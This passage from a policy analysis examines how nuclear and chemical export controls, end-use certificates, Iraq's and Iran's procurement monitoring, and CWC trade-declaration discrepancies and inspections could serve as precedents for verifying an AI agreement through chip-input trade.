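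None of these entries has a yearly quantity threshold like those in the chemical convention. Even a single tube of the right size needs a licence, while any number of tubes with walls a millimetre too thick can be exported without one under this entry. Having no threshold suits machines better than consumables, because one undeclared lithography machine might matter to a verifier but one bottle of photoresist would not.

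Exact measurements let a company see quickly whether it needs a licence, but they can become outdated as technology changes. By 2013 the group had raised the maximum diameter for centrifuges on the trigger list from 400 to 650 mm, but it did not raise the 400 mm limit for dual-use tubes to match until 2023. For about ten years, a 500 mm tube not specially made for a centrifuge was on neither list. The limits are also public, so a buyer can try to order something just outside them.

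Vague wording can make an entry cover more than governments intended. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the group's chair explained that one entry could be read as covering every purification system that used metal hydrides. Governments had meant only systems for purifying hydrogen isotopes, so they rewrote the entry.

In a more recent example, participants in 2025 lowered the outlet-temperature range for controlled turboexpanders, which cool a gas by letting it expand, to match how the machines operate. They also added helium to the entry (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). The IAEA republished both lists in April 2026 with the changes from the previous three years.

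General notes to the dual-use list close some easy loopholes. The entries cover second-hand goods as well as new ones. An exporter should not be able to avoid control by building a listed component into a larger unlisted machine if the component is the main element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Participants also say that exporting an item in parts should not defeat the controls, but they are still looking for a workable definition of "component parts". Chip-making machines would raise the same difficulty, since each contains many thousands of parts from other firms.

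### An order for carbon-fibre tubes

For dual-use goods, the exporting government judges the risk of diversion case by case, and an export does not automatically trigger safeguards. Suppose a European company receives an order for 400 carbon-fibre tubes with an inner diameter of 300 mm and walls 4 mm thick. The buyer is in a country that does not follow the group's guidelines and says it will make the tubes into rollers for paper mills.

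The company must first classify the tubes by comparing them with its national control list. The *UK Export Control List* (2025) marks entries from the group's dual-use list with an N and those from its trigger list with a T. If the company makes tubes of this size from one of the specified fibres, they fit the dual-use entry and it applies for a licence. If it had designed them as centrifuge rotors, they would come under the trigger list, and the buyer's government would have to meet all the conditions described above. The classification can also determine which office handles the application. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the Commerce Department covers dual-use goods and the commission covers nuclear equipment and material. The Department of Energy regulates transfers of nuclear technology and assistance.

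The licensing office then looks at the buyer. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), the exporting government should obtain an end-use declaration from the buyer and an assurance that neither the tubes nor any copies will be used in a nuclear explosive or in nuclear fuel work outside safeguards. Because the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the government also needs an assurance that the tubes will not be sent on to a third country without the exporting government's consent.

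These papers may be false, so the officer has to judge whether the stated use is plausible, for example whether thin-walled tubes are suitable for paper-mill rollers and whether this buyer makes rollers. The guidelines also list factors such as whether the buyer has taken part in secret or illegal purchasing or diverted earlier imports, and whether its country has nuclear plants outside safeguards. Weak export controls in the buyer's country also count against the sale, because the tubes might be sent on to another country.

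If the buyer changes the order to tubes with 13 mm walls, just outside the entry, the company may still need a licence under the catch-all control. Participating governments should require one for any unlisted item that is, or may be, intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity", which includes research, design, manufacture and testing. This rule is narrower than the one for listed goods, which also covers nuclear fuel work outside safeguards, but governments can apply stricter rules of their own.

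Catch-all controls make it much less useful to order something just outside a published limit, but they depend on somebody having a reason to suspect the buyer. Exporters need a licence for a tube whose dimensions are on the list, even if everyone involved thinks the buyer is honest, but they need one for an unlisted tube only if they or the government suspect a weapons programme. For common chip inputs such as industrial gases, a catch-all rule might be the only practical way to require a licence, and it would catch only buyers about whom somebody already had information.

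Before deciding, the officer checks for denial notifications, which are governments' reports of exports they have refused. Governments share these through a secure online system that the United States is responsible for. If another government has refused to export the same item to the same recipient, the officer's government must consult it before approving the sale. Otherwise, as Reitmann notes, a buyer could shop around until it found a willing supplier. The government that first refused does not get a veto, though. The system also works best when the buyer keeps using the same name, because a new front company might not produce a match.

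Each national government makes the final decision. Its licensing officers consult other parts of the government and then approve or refuse the application. The group never votes on applications and has no procedure for checking afterwards whether a government applied the guidelines correctly.

Most exports go ahead. According to figures Reitmann cites, about 2 per cent of the European Union's exports in 2022 came under export controls of any kind. Governments refused 0.04 per cent of all exports, or roughly one-fiftieth of the controlled trade. These figures cover far more than nuclear goods, but they suggest that denial notifications describe only a small part of the trade.

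### What other governments find out

Suppose the buyer splits its order between five suppliers in five countries and asks each for 80 tubes. If all five governments find the story plausible, they all approve the sale, and there is no refusal to trigger a denial notification. The dual-use guidelines encourage governments to exchange information "as necessary and appropriate", but they do not require routine reports of approved exports. No office is responsible for adding up the five orders and noticing that one buyer has 400 tubes.

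Under the chemical convention, by contrast, five large exports of thiodiglycol to one country should all appear in the yearly national data, alongside the importer's own total.

| What happens | Who learns of it under the nuclear suppliers' guidelines | Who learns of it under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| A government refuses an export of a listed dual-use good | The other participating governments | Nobody has a duty to report it |
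| A government refuses an unlisted export under the catch-all control | Other participating governments, if it chooses to share the refusal | Nobody has a duty to report it |
| A government approves an ordinary dual-use export | The guidelines require no routine report to other governments | For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, both governments report to the OPCW if the totals are above the thresholds |
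| A company makes the good and uses it at home | Nobody outside the country | For Schedule 2 chemicals, the OPCW receives a declaration if the site is above the threshold |

Refusals are the one thing the nuclear suppliers share more systematically. A refused order may show what a secret programme is trying to buy before it succeeds. The OPCW's data on completed trade would not include such an attempt. A system for chip inputs would benefit from records of both refusals and completed trade.

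The last row of the table shows the most serious gap for finding undeclared factories. Centrifuge tubes made domestically escape notice, as domestically made wafers would. The group also keeps no import records to match against exports. Even when all participants follow the rules, each government knows only about its own companies' sales and the sales that other governments refused.

The group also has no staff who could combine its members' records. It has no secretariat or general budget, so governments share the administrative work. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes documents and arranges meetings, Germany hosts the public website, and the chair rotates among governments, usually every year. The IAEA publishes the guidelines but does not administer them.

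The IAEA has long wanted the information on refused exports because it might help inspectors recognise a secret programme. Reitmann reports that participants could not agree to share it because some worried about the security of commercially sensitive details. Participants have also exchanged less information with each other as relations between several of them have worsened. A group for chip inputs that included both the United States and China would probably face the same trouble.

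Several of the world's largest shipping hubs are outside the group, although Reitmann describes some of them as models of how to carry out export controls. States can declare that they follow the guidelines without joining, as India, Israel, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates have done. Nobody in the group checks whether they do.

The older Zangger Committee does have a modest reporting system for completed trade. In 1974 its members agreed to exchange confidential annual reports on actual exports of trigger-list goods, or licences for them, to states without nuclear weapons that were outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Almost every state has now joined the treaty, so these reports cover very few buyers.

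### What the Additional Protocol adds

The IAEA receives some export records by another route, the Additional Protocol. A state can add this protocol to its safeguards agreement to give inspectors more information and wider access. The agency adopted the model text in 1997. States with a protocol in force must report their exports of specified nuclear equipment and non-nuclear materials. The drafters took the equipment list from the detailed annex to the group's trigger list.

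Each quarter, the exporting state tells the IAEA what it has sent, how much, when, and where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it. If the IAEA asks, an importing state with its own protocol must confirm what the exporter reported. The IAEA can therefore add up deliveries from several suppliers and compare the exporter's and importer's reports of a transfer, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group cannot do. It can also check the intended place of use against the nuclear facilities that the importing state has declared. If reactor components were sent to a place with no declared reactor, inspectors could ask why.

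For an AI agreement, this comparison of addresses would be more useful than the chemical convention's national trade totals, which do not show where in a country a chemical went. It would work only if the exporter reported honestly and the goods went to the stated address.

The matching is also less complete than in the chemical system, where importers report every year without being asked. If an exporting state leaves out a shipment, or has no protocol in force, the IAEA may have no report to prompt a request to the importer. The IAEA can learn a little about domestic production, because states must also declare certain manufacturing under the protocol, such as that of centrifuge rotor tubes. But the export reports do not cover items on the dual-use list. If the five governments approved the carbon-fibre tubes as parts for paper mills, the protocol would not require them to report the sales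 to the IAEA.

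## What is an end-use declaration worth, and who checks it?

The five governments that approved the carbon-fibre tubes had little evidence beyond the buyer's claim about paper mills. An end-use declaration puts such a claim in writing. Its value depends on who signs it and how likely anyone is to discover a false claim.

### From a buyer's word to a right to visit

*Optional End-Use Certification* (2017) is a model form that the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, published for sales to Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. It contains nearly every promise that exporters ask for. The form has spaces for the seller, the importer, the end user, the goods and their quantity, the purpose and the place of use. If the buyer plans to build the goods into something else or resell them, it must name the product or the next customer.

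The end user signs first, stating the goods' purpose and location and promising that neither the goods nor any copies will help make weapons of mass destruction. A declaration signed only by the buyer is the weakest kind. If it is false, the exporting country's courts may be unable to act against a company abroad.

An Iranian ministry or the country's atomic energy organisation then certifies the same facts, which makes the form an end-use certificate. This is stronger because a government has vouched for the claim and may have to explain itself later. The certificate protects well against private smugglers but poorly against a state that is itself smuggling, as a state equipping an undeclared fab would be.

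The certifying government also promises not to transfer the goods, even within Iran, without the exporting state's consent. Moving them to another factory without that consent is a breach, whatever the new factory makes. But the exporting state still needs a way to find out that the goods have moved.

The strongest promise on the form is to allow visits. Iran agrees that the exporting state may verify the use of dual-use goods, and that the IAEA may visit the sites where trigger-list goods are meant to be used. Outsiders can then check whether the goods are being used as declared.

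### Chemical trade with members and outsiders

The Chemical Weapons Convention mostly doesn't use end-use certificates. Its trade rules depend on the chemical's schedule and on whether the other country is a member, according to a chapter by OPCW staff in a World Trade Organization book.

Schedule 1 chemicals may go only to another member, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical attack. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer, but for up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical testing, they may give notice on the day. After the year ends, each government also reports every transfer individually, with the recipient and the purpose.

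For its first three years, the convention let members trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members that supplied end-use certificates. Since 29 April 2000 it has banned this trade, except for some weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods.

The certificate is now required only for Schedule 3 chemicals, which members may still export to non-members. The exporting government must obtain a certificate from the recipient state that lists the types and quantities of chemicals, their end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. The recipient must also promise that the chemicals will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again. But a country outside the convention has not accepted OPCW inspections, so no international inspector can visit the addresses on the certificate.

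Very little trade can still fall under this rule, because the OPCW has 193 member states and only a handful of possible buyers remain outside, among them Egypt, Israel and North Korea. OPCW staff credit the trade rules with encouraging countries to join. This is plausible, since a chemical industry cut off from Schedule 2 imports has a reason to want membership. An AI agreement would probably begin with far fewer members, so its rules for selling chip inputs to non-members would matter much more. The chemical precedent suggests requiring certificates for a short transition and then banning sales to non-members, at least for the more revealing goods.

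### Iraq: two reports for every shipment

Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War show how little an end-user certificate can be worth. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq from 2002, later reviewed the evidence. According to its *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons precursors through chains of brokers, front companies and foreign banks. Several hundred tonnes of one key precursor came from a supplier who had received a false end-user certificate.

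After the Gulf War, the Security Council banned Iraq from having weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and sent inspectors to enforce the ban. Sanctions stopped most trade, but Iraq would eventually need to import ordinary industrial goods again, so the Council approved a system for monitoring those imports in resolution 1051 of 1996. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995) sets out the design. The system required both Iraq and the exporting government to give advance notice of a sale, but each exporting government still decided whether to allow it.

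Suppose Iraq wanted to buy a fermenter for a vaccine factory. The steps would have been these:

1. Iraq filed a form with the UN monitoring centre in Baghdad, which sent it to a joint unit of UN and IAEA staff in New York.
2. The unit gave the transaction a number, and Iraq passed the number to the seller.
3. The seller's government filed its own form before shipment, giving the item, the supplier, the end user and the expected date.
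4. Inspectors could meet the fermenter at the border, put a tag on it and later check that it was in the vaccine factory. Copies of the contract and shipping papers had to travel with it.

The UN Security Council required all states to give notification, so a seller could not avoid it by being outside a suppliers' group. A transit country that learned goods were really going to Iraq had to tell the joint unit. The unit's staff would also watch for totals that exceeded Iraq's civilian needs. If they found any, they would first ask Iraq to stop buying, then recommend that all states make no new commitments to sell.

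Under the strictest rule, if inspectors found a listed item in Iraq and nobody had filed a notification form for it, there was a strong presumption that Iraq had bought it for a prohibited purpose, and the inspectors could have it disposed of. They could also search anywhere in the country, including border posts, without notice.

From 1996 until the inspectors left in 1998, UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports in forbidden programmes. But inspectors found several cases where Iraqi facilities had acquired listed goods outside the system. Iraq said the goods came from the "local market", meaning private Iraqi traders who had imported them. Checking paperwork alone would not have revealed these purchases, because none existed for them.

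This is a good record, but it covers a short period. Most of Iraq's trade was still under sanctions, and inspectors had rights of entry that few states would accept unless they had just lost a war. UNMOVIC also had some stake in the verdict, since it had helped run the system.

The inspectors' absence from December 1998 until November 2002 is a rough test of how much they mattered. Supplier governments kept sending notifications. Iraq stopped sending its own, though it kept filling them in and handed them over when the inspectors were about to return. In those years a state-owned Iraqi company imported at least 380 missile engines through one local trader and one foreign one. Iraq also bought other missile equipment abroad, and some of its purchases went into a missile that UNMOVIC ruled illegal in 2003.

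The comparison is imperfect because Iraq also had more money to spend in the later period. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had put the dual-use chemical and biological goods to forbidden use, and Iraq eventually declared most of those it had acquired irregularly. Still, half of the reporting system continued without inspectors and did not stop Iraq from acquiring the engines. UNMOVIC concluded that certificates without visits could not solve the problem of goods moving through third countries, and that only the combination of national export controls, universal notification and on-site checks gave enough confidence.

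The best Iraqi example of a purchase record revealing hidden activity predates this system. Inspectors found packaging from materials used to grow bacteria and traced it to a foreign supplier, who told them which types Iraq had bought and how much. They used these figures to press Iraq, which disclosed parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995. Suppliers' records also helped inspectors identify dozens of pieces of chemical processing equipment that Iraq had not declared.

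These were investigations of old sales by inspectors who were already in the country, so they don't show that routine declarations would have alerted anyone. They do show how useful a seller's records can be against a lying buyer. Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked to the inspectors, but not which ones or how much they had said, and in many cases it volunteered the names of suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. An agreement on chip inputs could try to reproduce this uncertainty by withholding sellers' reports from the buyer's government, at least until that government had filed its own.

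### Iran: every purchase needs approval

The 2015 nuclear deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA) went further and required permission for each purchase. From January 2016, any state that wanted to let a company sell Iran something on either of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists had to send a proposal through a new "Procurement Channel", even if the customer was a car factory. States were also supposed to submit proposals for unlisted goods that they judged could help Iran break the deal.

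The Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) explains what an exporting state had to include in a proposal. The state had to describe the goods and name the exporter, the importer and any separate end user. It had to give the address where the goods would be used, which might not be the customer's head office, and attach an end-use certificate from the Iranian authorities. It also had to confirm that it had a right to verify the end use and could exercise that right.

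The working group consisted of Iran and the six powers that had negotiated with it (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), with an EU official as coordinator. Under the JCPOA's *Annex IV*, members had 20 working days to respond to a proposal, and any member could extend this to 30. If nobody had objected by then, the group recommended approval. An objection normally blocked the proposal, although two members could refer it to a higher commission, which also needed consensus. Iran therefore took part in decisions about its own purchases but could not approve them alone. The Security Council made the final decision.

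By December 2024 the channel had handled 52 proposals from five countries, according to Frazier (2024), *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*. The Council had approved 37 and not approved 5, and the proposing states had withdrawn the other 10. The average case took 50 days. About one in eight of the proposals that reached a decision failed, a much higher share than in the EU's controlled trade as a whole, as one would expect for sales of nuclear-related goods to Iran.

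Most of these proposals came early. The United Nations' 2018 report *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* counted 37 by June 2018, a month after the United States left the deal, and its 2020 report of the same title counted 48 by June 2020. So only four more arrived in the following four and a half years, most likely because the United States had restored its own sanctions and companies no longer wanted to trade with Iran. But the working group continued to meet, and had met 99 times by May 2025, according to the JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025).

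Albright and Stricker knew of no reported end-use visits in Iran to check goods after delivery, as of the mid-2017 update to their critical review, *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (2016). About two-thirds of the first 16 proposals came from Germany, and they covered goods such as machine tools, capacitors and carbon fibre. The car industry was the most common declared customer, with six proposals, but Albright and Stricker pointed out that Iran and other states had previously used car makers, oil companies and dental suppliers as fronts. Officials told them that an agency typically had one to five days to review a proposal, which leaves little time to investigate an unfamiliar company.

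It was also awkward that, for dual-use goods, the right to visit belonged to the exporting state. The commission's experts could join in if that state asked or if the commission thought it necessary when approving the sale. A government that has just helped one of its companies win an order may not want to discover that the customer lied. For chip inputs, it would be safer to give the right to the verifying body as well as to the exporting state.

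The deal exempted some sensitive work from prior approval, including the conversion of centrifuges at the Fordow plant and the redesign of the Arak reactor. For this work, states only had to notify the Security Council and the commission. Albright and Stricker blamed the exemptions on pressure from Russia and China, which were responsible for the two projects.

### What went around the channel

At the end of 2017 the United Nations had received no reports of nuclear-related sales that bypassed the channel, although the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had seized one shipment in May 2016 and three more during 2017. The UAE told the UN about all four in April 2018. They contained 40 pieces of tungsten, 10 capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances by the mass of their atoms or molecules. The United States also reported that carbon fibre and aluminium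 alloys had reached Iran without approval, and later put the aluminium at 50 tonnes or more.

Lincy and Mostatabi (2018), in *Illicit Nuclear Trade Continues Despite Procurement Channel*, noted that such materials can be used to make centrifuge parts if they meet certain specifications. The United Nations' *Sixth report of the Secretary-General* (2018) recorded that two of the countries where the seized goods were made disagreed with the Emirates about whether the goods met the specifications. One found that the tungsten pieces did not exceed the list's threshold of 90 per cent tungsten, and the other that the capacitors fell short of the listed ratings. Neither item had needed approval. A third country agreed that the spectrometer was on the list. Lincy and Mostatabi suggested that UN experts inspect such seizures themselves, which they did not appear to have done.

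The known evasion consists of one instrument that its country of manufacture confirmed was on the list, a titanium rod of uncertain status, and the shipments that the United States reported. Governments acting on their own supplied all of these leads. The channel's staff had no Iranian import records to compare with exporters' proposals, so no discrepancy would alert them to a sale that nobody had proposed.

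Iran responded that the exporting state was responsible for seeking approval. Iran was right about who filed the form, but Annex IV also committed every participant, including Iran, to engage only in approved transfers. Iran could not have made this argument under the Iraqi system, because the buyer had to file too.

Like the suppliers' group, the channel did not cover what Iran made for itself. Frazier's report notes that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges and their rotors after Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and had the agency's extra monitoring equipment removed.

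In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom declared Iran in serious breach of the deal and began snapback, a 30-day process to restore earlier UN sanctions. The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The three countries hold that the old sanctions returned in September. China, Iran and Russia reject this and say that the resolution behind the channel expired on 18 October. The channel has ended under either interpretation.

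### Checks by the seller

The seller sees an order before any government does, and often knows best whether it makes sense. "Know Your Customer" rules have long required banks to check who their customers are, and the OPCW has now adapted the idea for chemicals. OPCW's *Strengthening chemical security* (2025) describes a workshop in Nairobi in February 2025 where experts and people from industry discussed draft guidelines. The OPCW launched the final version at its annual conference of member states in late 2026.

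*OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (Indian Chemical News, 2026) reports that the OPCW's *Indicative Guidelines on Know Your Customer (KYC) in the Chemical Supply Chain* offer companies tools for assessing customers and recognising suspicious transactions, partly because online sales and longer supply chains have made trade harder to monitor. The guidelines create no new treaty duty and are too recent to have a track record.

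Checks by sellers are most useful for unlisted goods, because a catch-all control depends on someone becoming suspicious. But companies need to know what to look for. Lincy and Mostatabi proposed that the UN publish the goods Iran had sought illegally, including those just below the listed specifications, and the routes and methods it preferred. The confidentiality of the Procurement Channel made this difficult.

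A careful seller can catch a trading company with no factory, or a customer who cannot explain an order, but a state that buys through its own genuine industries is much harder to catch. Iraq's chemical weapons programme placed contracts through the state organisation for oil refineries and gas, a real body that did need chemical equipment. A state hiding a fab could similarly order through a declared one, and the photoresist supplier would find a well-known customer with an obvious need for photoresist.

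### When a declaration becomes evidence

A signature alone is almost no evidence, because dishonest buyers will sign too. A declaration becomes evidence when a false one would probably conflict with something the buyer does not control, such as the seller's separate report or what a visitor finds at the address. A Schedule 3 certificate from a non-member fails this test. Iran's certificates came with a right to visit and could have become evidence, but that right does little to deter cheating if nobody seems to use it. Iraq's paired notifications produced evidence while inspectors were there to follow the goods.

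Even then, the evidence was mostly about goods that Iraq had chosen to declare. A state building a secret fab would try to keep its purchases off the forms, as Iraq did with its missile engines. The most useful precedent is probably the Iraq rule on missing notifications. It works like the chemical convention's duty to declare plants, but would apply to a single unreported lithography machine. The list would have to be clear enough to prevent arguments like the one over the tungsten. The rule would suit machines much better than gases, which a fab uses up.

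## How well have chemical declarations detected diversion?

In Iraq, a missing notification could count as evidence because inspectors were there to follow it up. But missing and mismatched reports are routine in the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade reporting, which covers ordinary commerce among nearly all the world's countries.

According to the OPCW, governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals to other members for 2023. Each transfer is in effect a year's trade in one chemical between two countries. Half of them, 807, were above the declaration threshold. The exporter's and importer's reports did not match in 567 of those 807 (70 per cent), involving 89 states. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives almost the same figures for 2019, with 581 discrepancies among 817 transfers, involving 92 states.

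*MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) calculates the rate at 66 per cent or higher in every year from 2017. Its figure for 2023 is 75 per cent, based on information from the OPCW in January 2025. The OPCW's later count is lower, perhaps because governments had corrected some of their reports by then.

### Why honest reports disagree

OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of discrepancies. An official may enter litres instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others.

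Many other discrepancies arise because two governments apply different rules or collect data differently. The OPCW found that these were the most common causes when it reviewed states' explanations for their 2015 discrepancies (*Survey on the Implementation of National Measures*, 2017).

Thresholds are one such difference. The convention's thresholds apply to a country's yearly total, but some governments apply them to each company. Suppose three firms sell 1.2, 0.7 and 0.7 tonnes of a Schedule 2B chemical to the same foreign buyer. If the exporting country requires firms to report only sales of a tonne or more, it will declare 1.2 tonnes, while the importing country will declare 2.6. The gap of 1.4 tonnes is large enough to count as a discrepancy, even though every firm obeyed its country's law. Britain avoids this problem by setting no minimum for these declarations, according to the UK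 government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

Mixtures cause even more confusion, partly because some governments count more dilute mixtures than the convention requires. In one example in the OPCW's guidance, the exporter counts mixtures with concentrations above 10 per cent and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importer uses the convention's 30 per cent limit and declares 21 tonnes. In another, a country exports 58 tonnes of a flame retardant made of two scheduled chemicals. The exporter declares the mixture under the mixture's registry number, while the importer declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. This produces three discrepancies, even though both governments have accounted for every tonne. Several national authorities told Vestergaard and colleagues that a top cause of discrepancies was companies misidentifying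 or failing to report a scheduled chemical in a mixture.

A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January can cause two discrepancies, one in each year's figures.

Declarations can also be wrong about where a chemical came from or went. An exporter may name a country that the cargo only passed through. A government may not know about goods in a free port on its own territory. Some companies report the country that paid for the goods rather than the one that received them. Sales within a customs union, such as the EU, count as international transfers under the convention but not under customs rules, so a small firm may never realise it has to report them. A government that bases its declaration on export permits may include shipments the seller later cancelled.

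Until 2017, international customs codes were often too broad to identify individual chemicals, which limited the use of customs records for checking declarations. Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride and thionyl chloride, for example, shared one code. In January 2017 the World Customs Organization introduced more specific codes for the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals, including thiodiglycol. The discrepancy rate still rose, from 66 per cent for 2017 to 71 per cent for 2019. Countries adopted the new codes at different speeds, so these figures are not a fair test of them. Better codes also do not help authorities that cannot see customs data, and some national authorities described customs to Vestergaard and colleagues as a "black box".

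The OPCW tells governments about their discrepancies in the summer, and resolving one can take from several months to more than a year. Sometimes the other country never replies. The reply form lets a government answer that it has checked its figures and found nothing wrong, and if both governments say this, the discrepancy remains. A government with something to hide could give the same answer, or it could claim a typing error, in which case the OPCW would amend the record.

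Mismatches are much rarer for Schedule 1 chemicals, whose transfers governments report individually. Seventeen states declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and both the sender and the receiver had filed for 28 of them. Matching is easier here partly because the trade is tiny and involves only a few laboratories and government facilities. Still, the result suggests that reports on individual shipments are much easier to match than yearly totals.

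### What a mismatch proves

Suppose that 1 per cent of declared transfers hide a diversion, though nobody knows the true figure. Suppose also that every diversion causes a mismatch, and that 70 per cent of honest transfers do too.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 transfers are diversions, and that all 10 have mismatched reports. Of the 990 honest transfers, 693 also have mismatched reports. An analyst who picks one of these 703 mismatches at random has about a 1.4 per cent chance of finding a diversion. The chance was already 1 per cent before comparing the reports, so the analyst has learned almost nothing from the comparison.

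If only 5 per cent of honest transfers mismatched, there would be about 50 honest mismatches alongside the 10 diversions. The chance that any one mismatch was a diversion would rise to about 17 per cent, and a small team could investigate all 60 cases in a year.

Not every diversion causes a mismatch. A state could import thiodiglycol openly, report every tonne, and then send half of it to a secret plant. Its figures would still match the exporter's. The table shows the results if only half of diversions cause a mismatch, still assuming that 1 per cent of transfers hide a diversion.

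| Honest transfers that mismatch | Diversions that mismatch | Chance that a mismatched transfer is a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | All | 1.4% |
| 70% | Half | 0.7% |
| 5% | All | 17% |
| 5% | Half | 9% |

The second row looks odd but is correct. If diverters keep their paperwork in better order than ordinary traders do, a mismatch is weak evidence of honesty, and it lowers the estimated chance of diversion below the analyst's starting 1 per cent.

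A real analyst would do better than this, because some discrepancies deserve far more attention than others. A 40-tonne gap in thiodiglycol that recurs every year, with a partner that never replies, matters more than a one-off gap in flame retardant. But the OPCW's yearly figures include the number of discrepancies but not their sizes or how many remain unexplained, so outsiders cannot tell how many resemble the thiodiglycol example. Vestergaard and colleagues worked on the problem for nearly four years, in close contact with the OPCW, and do not report any case in which a discrepancy led anyone to diverted chemicals.

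Vestergaard and colleagues were testing a possible remedy, a shared electronic ledger called MATCH. The buyer and seller each enter a shipment, and the system flags any difference so that the companies can correct it before their governments add up the totals. Twelve national authorities and the OPCW tried it with invented countries and companies. A prominent criticism during the project was that it amounted to "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". Vestergaard's team accepts that the ledger would not catch a smuggler who stays outside the reporting system, but replies that nobody can tell which mismatches deserve an investigation until honest traders' books balance.

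Chemical declarations can reveal a diversion only if it leaves a trace in the trade figures. Detecting a diversion inside the importing country requires a visit to the plant.

### Two hundred inspections

The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 2024. The share of sites it reached varied widely by class.

| Class of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
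| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At this rate, the OPCW would visit a Schedule 2 site every five or six years on average, and a plant making unlisted organic chemicals about every 32 years. It used to carry out somewhat more inspections, with 241 a year from 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic cut the number to about 80.

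The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious kind of finding. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the government add information to its declaration. In three more cases, they found on arrival that the plant was open to inspection only because of errors in the declaration.

Inspections find many mistakes in declarations. It is much harder to say whether they would find a weapons programme, because finding none could have several explanations.

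On the most favourable assumptions, the 200 sites were a random sample and inspectors recognised every violation they came across. Then 200 clean visits would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a violation rate above about 1.5 per cent. Some 75 of the 5,072 sites open to inspection could still be in violation. If inspectors recognised only half of violations, the limit would double to 3 per cent. They took samples for analysis in only six of the 200 inspections, so it would be optimistic to assume they would notice every change of product.

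The larger problem is that a government planning to make nerve gas has little reason to do so at a declared site. If every violator uses a hidden plant, inspectors will find no violations at declared sites, however many violators there are. Inspections still help in that case, because the violator has to pay for a separate plant and keep it secret. But inspectors cannot tell from a clean record alone whether there are no weapons programmes or all of them have moved elsewhere, so known programmes are a better test.

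### Iraq: the battlefield came first

Iraq built up its chemical arsenal in the 1980s, before the convention existed. Iran complained to the United Nations that Iraq was using gas against its troops, and in March 1984 specialists sent by the Secretary-General provided the first international confirmation that mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun had been used.

By then Iraq had been buying precursors abroad for several years. One supplier, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat, sold it large amounts of thiodiglycol. A court in The Hague did not convict him of complicity in war crimes until 2005.

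Today's declarations might not have caught these purchases earlier, because Iraq bought through brokers and front companies, with false certificates. A direct sale of several hundred tonnes of thiodiglycol to Iraq would have stood out in the yearly national data, which show the trade in each chemical with each partner. With intermediaries involved, though, the exporter might well have declared the sale to some other country. That country would have reported no import, or a smaller one, and the OPCW would have had to pick out this discrepancy from hundreds of innocent ones.

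The convention's ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members might have made more difference than its declarations. If Iraq had stayed outside the convention, no member could lawfully have sold it thiodiglycol. But the ban would have worked by denying supply rather than detecting diversion, and brokers could have tried to evade it in the same way. Several Western governments had reached a similar conclusion about denying supply by 1985, when they began to coordinate their export controls on precursors in what became the Australia Group.

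### Syria: a lie that inspectors spotted but could not disprove

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after the sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under the threat of American air strikes. Its government had admitted to having chemical weapons the year before, and foreign intelligence agencies had suspected it for much longer, so declarations played no part in revealing that the programme existed. The useful test is whether they exposed what Syria continued to hide after joining.

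Chemical declarations have detected diversion, up to a point. Syria had to submit a full account of its chemical weapons programme, and an OPCW team began questioning it in April 2014. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 outstanding issues. Under this pressure Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research laboratories, activities involving six chemical agents and a substantial number of munitions. This is good evidence for Baker's argument that a detailed false declaration is easier to disprove than a vague one.

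Inspectors also had access they do not have at ordinary chemical plants. A 2016 decision called for the OPCW to inspect two sites of Syria's military research centre twice a year, with access to every room. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, Barzah. Six years later, Syria had still not given them enough technical information to close the matter.

But the team resolved only seven of the 26 issues. Year after year the OPCW reported that it could not consider the declaration accurate and complete. It knew the account was false but could not find the missing weapons. The OPCW's summary of this work mentions sampling and questions about Syria's submissions, but no discrepancy in the trade figures.

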